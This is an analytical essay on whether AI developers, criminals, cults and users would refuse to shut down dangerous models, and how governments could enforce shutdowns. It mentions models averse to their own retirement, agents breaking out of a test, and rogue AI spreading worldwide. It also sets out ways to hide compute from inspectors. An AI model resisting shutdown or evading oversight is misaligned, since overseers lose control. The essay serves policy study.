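Many developers also believe that somebody else will build dangerous AI anyway. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given this reason for taking part in the race. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and in July Musk launched a new AI company, xAI.

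This belief can be self-fulfilling. If ten companies each expect the other nine to continue, all ten continue, and each turns out to be right. This is the two governments' problem with more players. A company that continues only because of its rivals ought to welcome a rule that binds them all, so its lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its statements about risk. The companies that have asked for enforceable limits therefore seem to be motivated more by distrust than by ambition, although they won't have proved it until a limit requires them to give something up.

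### A race with more teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could lead developers to take risks that all of them understand. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

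The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se*. But it also makes its own victory more dangerous, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

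*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster, five teams 80%, and ten teams 90%.

The result changes when teams know more. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with an enmity of 0.5. When *μ* is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference in capability between the least and most capable teams. When *μ* is 5, it gains only a fifth of that difference.

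| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 5 | Five teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing. Today's developers publish test scores and study one another's models, so the bottom row probably describes them best, and in that row extra teams always raise the risk.

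In that row the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.1 ahead has a safety level of only 0.2 when *e* is 0.5. So a reckless developer in second place can make the leader reckless without winning. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which somebody acts by mistake, because here every team knows exactly how much danger it is creating.

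The model supports merging projects and reducing hostility, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. But in the model, everyone is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, so inspectors who reveal that two rivals are nearly level could increase the danger if the race resumed. However, the model leaves out agreements to stop, which are the main reason for inspections during a halt. It also assumes that the first powerful AI decides the outcome for everyone. If coming second is still worth something, developers have less reason to take risks to be first.

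### Criminals and groups that want mass harm

Ordinary criminals would refuse to shut a system down because they profit from it. A ransomware gang that makes money from a model would ignore a recall notice, as it ignores other laws. But the gang doesn't want to end civilisation, because it needs victims who can pay.

Groups that do want mass death are much rarer. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader prophesied an apocalypse. It had thousands of followers, a lot of money, and members trained in chemistry, medicine and biology. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but it had used a strain meant for animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. It later released the nerve gas sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring thousands.

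Aum Shinrikyo shows that a well-funded organisation with trained scientists can want to kill people indiscriminately. It tried to do so, and no appeal to reason would have stopped it. Its record supports both sides of the argument about whether AI would make such groups more capable. The group failed repeatedly despite its money, which fits the evidence that practical skill is a serious barrier. But some of its mistakes came from a lack of knowledge, and a good adviser could have pointed them out.

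In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that a single person who wanted to destroy humanity could eventually be able to do it. If people learn how to build a superintelligent AI that pursues whatever goal it receives, and the method becomes public, someone with the skill and equipment could give it that goal. The possible motives Bengio lists include anger over injustice, racial hatred, conspiracy theories, religious cults and psychosis. He contrasts such an AI with a nuclear bomb, which takes enormous resources to build and destroys one city or region.

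The motives on Bengio's list are well documented, but the rest of his argument is conjecture. It depends on a system powerful enough for such an attack, a public method for building it, and affordable hardware. It also depends on nobody else's AI being able to stop the attack, although defenders would presumably have had such systems first. He wrote that existing models were fortunately not capable enough. If his conditions ever hold, though, persuading most people to behave well would achieve almost nothing.

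AI could also increase the number of people with such aims. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a scenario in which persuasive AI systems help extremists recruit people with technical skills, which Aum had to do without AI. Martin also warns that measures against terrorists can conflict with measures against tyranny, because surveillance introduced to stop terrorists can gradually become a tool of tyranny.

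### People who welcome replacement by AI

Some people think humanity should eventually give way to AI. The best known is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He reasons that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

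Sutton encourages people to feel proud of this, as they would of their children. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton asked the Wall Street Journal whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did something wrong. If people really were holding the universe back, he said, "I think it would be OK" for them to lose their place. In the summary of his talk *The future of AI*, he argues against centralised control based on fear.

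The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella goes further and makes replacing humanity a goal. According to a WIRED story excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he wants developers to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself".

These statements show what Sutton and Faggella believe, but not that either would keep a dangerous system running against an order. Sutton also told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which is hard to reconcile with ignoring everyone who objects. His argument that succession is inevitable depends on the claim that nobody can arrange the world's affairs, and a binding halt would be a counterexample. Patel pointed out that even if some succession will come, people can still care a great deal about what the successors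 are like.

The number of people in AI companies who hold such views is uncertain. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the Journal that "the number of people who hold that belief is small" but that they have great influence. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls that at a party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life a desirable next step in evolution. Such anecdotes are weak evidence about what a company would do under pressure.

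Inferring such views from public remarks is risky. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", meaning a species that exists to start something else. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took this as a wish for machines to replace humans. Musk has also called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, so the remark could be a dark joke.

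In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that the label "AI successionism" hides a larger group. Many influential people in Silicon Valley, on this account, want posthumans to take over but insist that those posthumans be transformed versions of themselves. They would probably oppose a long halt, because it would delay their own transformation. But they would probably support an emergency shutdown of a system that threatened to kill them before they could transform.

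### People attached to a model

The largest public campaigns against shutting down AI models have come from ordinary users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed from ChatGPT an older model, GPT-4o, which had a warm, chatty style. Users protested under the name Keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026), and it did so on 13 February.

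If 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users chose GPT-4o, that would be 100,000 people for every 100 million users. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, campaigners called the figure misleading because free users couldn't select GPT-4o and the service kept switching paying users to GPT-5. By 11 October a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices in February.

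Wu collected 61,846 Keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts and used a language model to classify them. The categories overlap, and Wu has published only preliminary checks of the classification.

| Demand | Share of posts that made any demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep access | 42% |
| More choice for users | 20% |
| Rights and welfare, of people or AI | 12% |
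| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 4% |

Many of these users had practical complaints. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts about losing the freedom to choose were more likely to mention rights. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as a grief reaction rather than a rational judgement of lost ability, but a designer whose business relied on GPT-4o suffered a practical loss regardless of her feelings.

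The same paper mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That would be a safety problem even if the model didn't intend it. Families suing OpenAI over users' suicides allege that ChatGPT encouraged the deaths (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT*). The users most devoted to a harmful model may be badly placed to notice the harm.

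Users of a closed model can complain about its withdrawal but can't prevent it. They have succeeded only once, when OpenAI could easily reverse its decision. Some campaigners have since asked for GPT-4o's weights, which would let them keep the model running whatever OpenAI wanted. Few people have shown interest so far. One petition for the weights had 472 signatures in October, about 2% as many as the main petition.

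Other people object to retirement for the model's own sake. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, presents evidence that many models, especially older Claude ones, are strongly averse to their own retirement. Starlight therefore considers retirement disrespectful to them and worries that it could damage how future models behave. A model's statements about its own end are poor evidence of an inner life, since it learned to write from people who fear death, but nobody can yet rule out that it has one.

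Belief in AI sentience is fairly common. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, one in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69% also supported a ban on developing sentient AI, so the tens of millions of Americans who hold the first two views would not necessarily refuse to shut a system down, and those who worry about AI suffering may well support a halt.

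A developer can also shut a model down without destroying it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it interviewed the model about its wishes and kept it available to paying users. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous model could store the weights without running them. That should satisfy many people who believe deletion would be a kind of killing, but somebody could steal the stored copy.

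### How many refusers matter

The number of refusers matters less than whether any of them can do what the shutdown is meant to prevent. A single developer can defeat a withdrawal by refusing, and users' opinions matter only if they change the developer's mind. A halt fails if even one refuser can train a frontier model. At the chip prices used earlier, renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so a government has a reasonable chance of knowing every organisation that could attempt one.

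Weaker groups that refuse to shut down their systems become a problem later, as the compute needed for a given ability falls. A halt that began with a handful of important refusers might have hundreds within a few years.

Many more people would refuse a recall from the start. GLM-5.3's model card showed 410,074 downloads for one month. If each download went to a different person and 99.9% of those people deleted their copy when asked, about 410 copies would remain, and any holder could make more. Most of the 410 holders would probably be harmless enthusiasts, but nobody could easily tell which ones were not.

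The damage a single refuser does also depends on the technology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus that it was too early to try. He went to prison, and the harm was limited to a few children. The same year, scientists discovered that someone was releasing large amounts of a banned CFC, and they later traced the emissions mainly to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery, and the ozone layer's recovery was delayed only slightly. In both cases, the wider restraint held because the refusal did limited damage and left others time to respond.

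A dangerous AI system might work the same way. If refusers can only add to the number of ordinary cyberattacks, society can tolerate some of them, as it tolerates some criminals. If Bengio or MIRI is right about superintelligence, one capable refuser is too many. The most committed refusers so far, such as Aum, have lacked the means to build a frontier model, while the companies and governments that could build one have a great deal to lose from a catastrophe.

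## Whether a refuser could be stopped

Governments could try to stop a refuser with measures ranging from fines to acts of war. The milder measures take little time or money, but they work mainly on companies that obey courts and need customers. The harsher ones work on more refusers but do much more damage to everyone else.

### Legal orders and the AI Kill Switch Act

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to rely on export law to get Fable 5 taken down. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress that would give the government a power designed for such cases. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security could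 order a company to use that ability.

The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

1. It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices.
2. It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

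The department could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term covers cases in which a system interfered with an instruction to shut it down, hid its abilities or actions from a monitor, pursued a goal nobody had intended, or did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and it could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

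Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The larger fine would ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, but a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year could, in principle, pay it out of revenue and keep defying the order. The department would have to hold a hearing before fining anyone. For a very rich company, the bigger threat is probably the clause that lets the Attorney General ask a court to intervene.

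As written, the bill might not have applied to either the June suspension or the Hugging Face break-in, although Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in a press release (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026) that it addresses the problems behind both. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak before anyone was known to have used it for harm, so there was probably no covered incident. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so if the law treated each model as a separate system, Fable 5 had no revenue from the previous year.

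The Hugging Face case has a different problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the attack began inside a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires "a controlled environment", and a court might decide that a test no longer meets that requirement once the agents have broken into another company. But a developer doesn't offer an unreleased model to anyone, so the second condition could still exclude the case.

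The same condition probably excludes a developer that only publishes weights, because a download is hardly a hosted service. Such a developer may also earn very little from the model. The cost threshold excludes other developers. By the estimate used earlier, the main training run for GLM-5 cost about $10 million in rented compute, a tenth of the threshold. A cloud company that hosted an open-weight model could be covered, but only if the model had cost enough to develop and earned the cloud company itself $500 million a year. The sponsors seem to have had closed models in mind. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu argued that the bill should pass quickly because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

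One clause could allow the department to extend the law to publishers of open weights. It would require the department to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, and to consider how developers make their weights available. But no publisher can stop a copy on somebody else's computer, so requiring publishers to keep the ability to stop copies would amount to banning publication. In the United States, such a rule would face the First Amendment problems described earlier, and a developer in Beijing could ignore it.

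On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill, though by then his party will control the House and he will be one of its leaders.

### Cutting off compute

When a refuser ignores an order, a government can turn to the refuser's suppliers. A cloud company can close an account in minutes without the customer's cooperation, but it has to know which customer to cut off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that two would make compute providers check who their customers are. Such checks would easily identify a firm that rents thousands of chips under its own name, but they would struggle to identify a gang that rents two servers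 through a front company, because the front looks like any other start-up.

Chipmakers have less immediate power, because a chip keeps working after its maker stops selling to the owner. Four of the eight proposals would therefore build kill switches into chips. Three include offline licensing, in which a chip stops working or slows down unless its digital permit is renewed periodically. A government could then disable a smuggled chip by refusing to renew its permit.

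Location checks are technically simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A delayed reply can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but not nearer.

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches, arguing that hackers could use them too. Later that year it developed software that lets customers check where their own chips are, but installing it was optional, and a refuser would presumably decline. New requirements also wouldn't cover the millions of chips already in use without such features. If all the chips were in monitored buildings, nobody would need a special switch, because a building's electricity could be cut. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the reliable last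 resort.

All these measures work much better against training than against running a finished model. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2 takes up 744 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least ten H100s and fits comfortably on 16. The table compares that with the training runs discussed earlier. The electricity figures use the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

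| Task | H100s | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Running GLM-5.2 | 16 | 21 kilowatts |
| Training GLM-5 in 100 days | 2,000 | 2.6 megawatts |
| Training with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 38 megawatts |
| Training with 10^27 FLOP in 100 days | 290,000 | 380 megawatts |

Sixteen H100s use about as much power as three home car chargers. At the prices used earlier, they cost about $770 a day to rent or $500,000 to buy. MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep clusters up to this size without declaring them, so even under a worldwide halt, a refuser could keep running GLM-5.2 on hardware that inspectors weren't monitoring.

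Cutting off compute would still limit how much a refuser could do. Sixteen chips can serve a small team or a modest number of agents. An attack by a thousand or more agents working at full speed, like the one at Hugging Face, would take far more hardware, which a cloud company would be more likely to notice.

### Finding hidden projects

A refuser that owns its chips has no supplier to cut it off, so a government has to find the chips first. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models need less compute. Inspectors can keep watching a declared data centre, and very few factories can make new chips, but a small hidden cluster has no distinctive outward signs.

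Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment. They would probably spot the building needed for either of the two largest training runs in the table, but could miss the one needed for GLM-5. Seeing a building doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In 2023 researchers estimated that the world had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts.

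Sales records can reveal smaller holdings of chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, although it had located the buildings for only 15% of the total. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. One percent of those would be 33,600 chips, roughly enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI used public sources and looked mainly for large sites, so an intelligence agency should do better.

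Data centres need specialised equipment besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking the suppliers who has been buying it. It also warns that an underwater data centre, or a hidden one with good security, would be hard to detect through inspections and satellite images. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100s at sea, but only with great effort. Very few companies make the pressure vessels needed, and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be much easier, since lorries and staff come and go there anyway.

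Power meters can expose such a building unless the owner generates its own electricity. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce a few hundred megawatts, so a determined state could power even a large project off the grid.

People are harder to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, a project with 100 people has a 63% chance of exposure in a year, and a project with ten has a 10% chance. Small projects are therefore safer from informants as well as from satellites.

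A government could also send inspectors to buildings that might contain a cluster. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least part of a hidden training run within two years. It assumes that the developer splits the run among many small sites connected over the internet and that the inspectors know how large those sites are.

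| Size of the hidden run | 16 chips per site, every visit succeeds | 16 chips per site, half succeed | 2,048 chips per site, every visit succeeds | 2,048 chips per site, half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,112 | 48,224 | 329 | 1,525 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,649 | 5,297 | 329 | 1,525 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 267 | 534 | 77 | 153 |

A visit counts as a success if inspectors who enter the right building find the chips. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

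Larger runs take fewer inspections because they occupy more sites, and inspectors need to find only one. If a run uses *k* sites and inspectors check a share *f* of all the buildings that could hold one, the chance of missing every site is about (1 − *f*)^*k*. To keep that chance to 5%, they have to check a share of

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 25 such sites, and inspectors would have to check 11% of the possible buildings. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 250 sites, and inspectors would have to check only 1.2%.

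This becomes a serious problem as training gets more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. With 16 chips per site, inspectors would then have to make 24,000 visits a year, up from about 2,600, to keep the same ability out of reach.

Nuclear inspections offer some encouragement. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four secret weapons efforts that other countries have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. It also cites assessments by the International Atomic Energy Agency that imply a detection probability of about 90%. That figure is hard to check because nobody can count the programmes that stayed hidden. Nuclear work also leaves physical traces that computing doesn't. And detection didn't always stop a programme. Israel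 bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, but North Korea went on to build a bomb.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that powerful states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI. Other governments would be in danger whether the rival's AI project succeeded or its developers lost control of it, so they would have good reason to act before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every government expects sabotage, none has much to gain from trying to dominate the others with AI.

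They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to tamper with the training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply.
4. Physical attacks on those sites, which they think governments would probably never need.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

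A state could try to protect its AI project by putting it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and push total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, while insiders and hackers could still get in. They would rather have governments agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

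The threat of sabotage deters a government only if its rival can tell when to act. A huge data centre is easy to see, but from outside it looks the same whether it is serving customers or training a system that improves itself. A breakthrough in methods might need no new building. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous project in time, an 80% chance of deciding to attack and an 80% chance of succeeding. The project then fails only 51% of the time, and an ambitious government might accept those odds.

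Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, since a single unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software could be enough. They add that the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections, which AI systems might one day carry out without revealing trade secrets. The claim about spying is plausible for today's companies, but a government that took the threat seriously would presumably start by securing its developers' phones.

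Sabotage could also lead to war. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But this also undermines deterrence, because a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug doesn't learn that its rival is willing to act. After an ordinary failure, a government might also wrongly suspect sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

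They propose making the escalation ladder common knowledge in advance, developing better cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles, and building data centres far from cities. These precautions would help, especially between governments that already talk to each other. In a crisis, though, each government would still have to guess whether a cyberattack on a power plant was the whole attack or the start of a larger one.

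The clearest gap in deterrence by sabotage is small actors. A cult has no giant data centre to attack and may not mind dying. Hendrycks and colleagues say their scheme works only if dangerous AI stays with rational actors, so they rely on nonproliferation, through chip controls and secure model weights, to keep it from everyone else. Sabotage also can't recall a model that people have already copied, though it can delay one that is still in training.

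### Last resorts

Suppose all of this fails, and a refuser's system spreads across the world's computers and threatens to kill people on a large scale. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three responses for RAND. He chose options that could have a global effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

The most destructive method is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive better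 than the electricity grid that people depend on. The explosions would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons.

Shutting down the internet would do less damage, but Vermeer doubts that anybody could do it completely. He considered three methods:

- **Withdrawing routes.** The largest network companies could stop telling other networks where to send traffic. The government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
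- **Disabling the address book.** Thirteen root servers help to translate website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the most practical method. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI system could store the numerical addresses and use them directly.
- **Cutting physical connections.** Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, so some traffic would get through.

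None of these would remove the system from the computers it already occupied, and people would have to hunt it down without the internet to help them coordinate.

The third response is to use other AI programs against the rogue system. One kind would multiply and use up computing power so that the rogue system had less. Another would find the system's copies and delete them. These programs would have an advantage because they could be given whole data centres, while the rogue system had to steal its resources. But a program that people restrict tightly may be too weak to win, and one with more freedom could become a second rogue system. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they don't exist yet. He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan joint responses in advance and concentrate on prevention.

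He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better when the targets are known. His pessimism therefore applies to a system that has already spread everywhere. A government has much better options against a refuser operating from one known building.

RAND also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack has hijacked vehicles, drones and other machines, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, and that the agents are spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

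The participants' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. The participants agreed on some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

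Participants also thought the government had little ability to shut down dangerous machines selectively, partly because it didn't know which ones were in use or who could switch them off. They asked for backup systems, a way to analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly, and a private channel to Beijing. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could become that private channel if both governments keep it working.

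The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack than of what would happen. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the scenario assumed that the agents had spread everywhere. Smith and colleagues intend to repeat the exercise with better tools and plans prepared in advance, which should show whether those would change the advice.

### Firms, states, criminal groups and individuals

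A government can usually stop a firm within its own borders. The firm has an address, bank accounts and executives who don't want to go to prison, and if they still refuse, officials can have the power cut off. Shutting down a closed model this way could take hours or days and would mainly hurt the customers who depend on it. The hard part is getting the legal authority to act before a disaster, which the AI Kill Switch Act mostly doesn't provide. Stopping a foreign firm depends on how willing its own government is to see it stopped.

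Nobody can force a nuclear-armed state to stop without an unacceptable risk of nuclear war. Its rivals can withhold chips and damage its projects, which might gain them months or a few years, and they can threaten to do it again. They would have to use that time to reach an agreement. If a weaker state depends on foreign chips, other countries could find a large project there and cripple it without risking a nuclear war, but they would have to act while the project was still large enough to find.

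Criminal groups fall somewhere in between. Police can't keep a gang from running GLM-5.3, but they can seize its servers, arrest members and make its work slower and more expensive. In February 2024 police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. The gang was back online within a week, though much weakened. Weakening a group is a tolerable result when the harm is extortion, but it would be far from enough against a group that needed to succeed only once, such as a cult trying to start a pandemic. Police would have to find that group before it acted.

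None of the methods described here would work against scattered individuals. A person with a capable model on a gaming computer has no cloud account to close, uses no unusual amount of electricity and has no colleagues to inform on them. Police might catch someone who used the model for a crime, but they couldn't identify everyone who had kept a copy without searching millions of homes.
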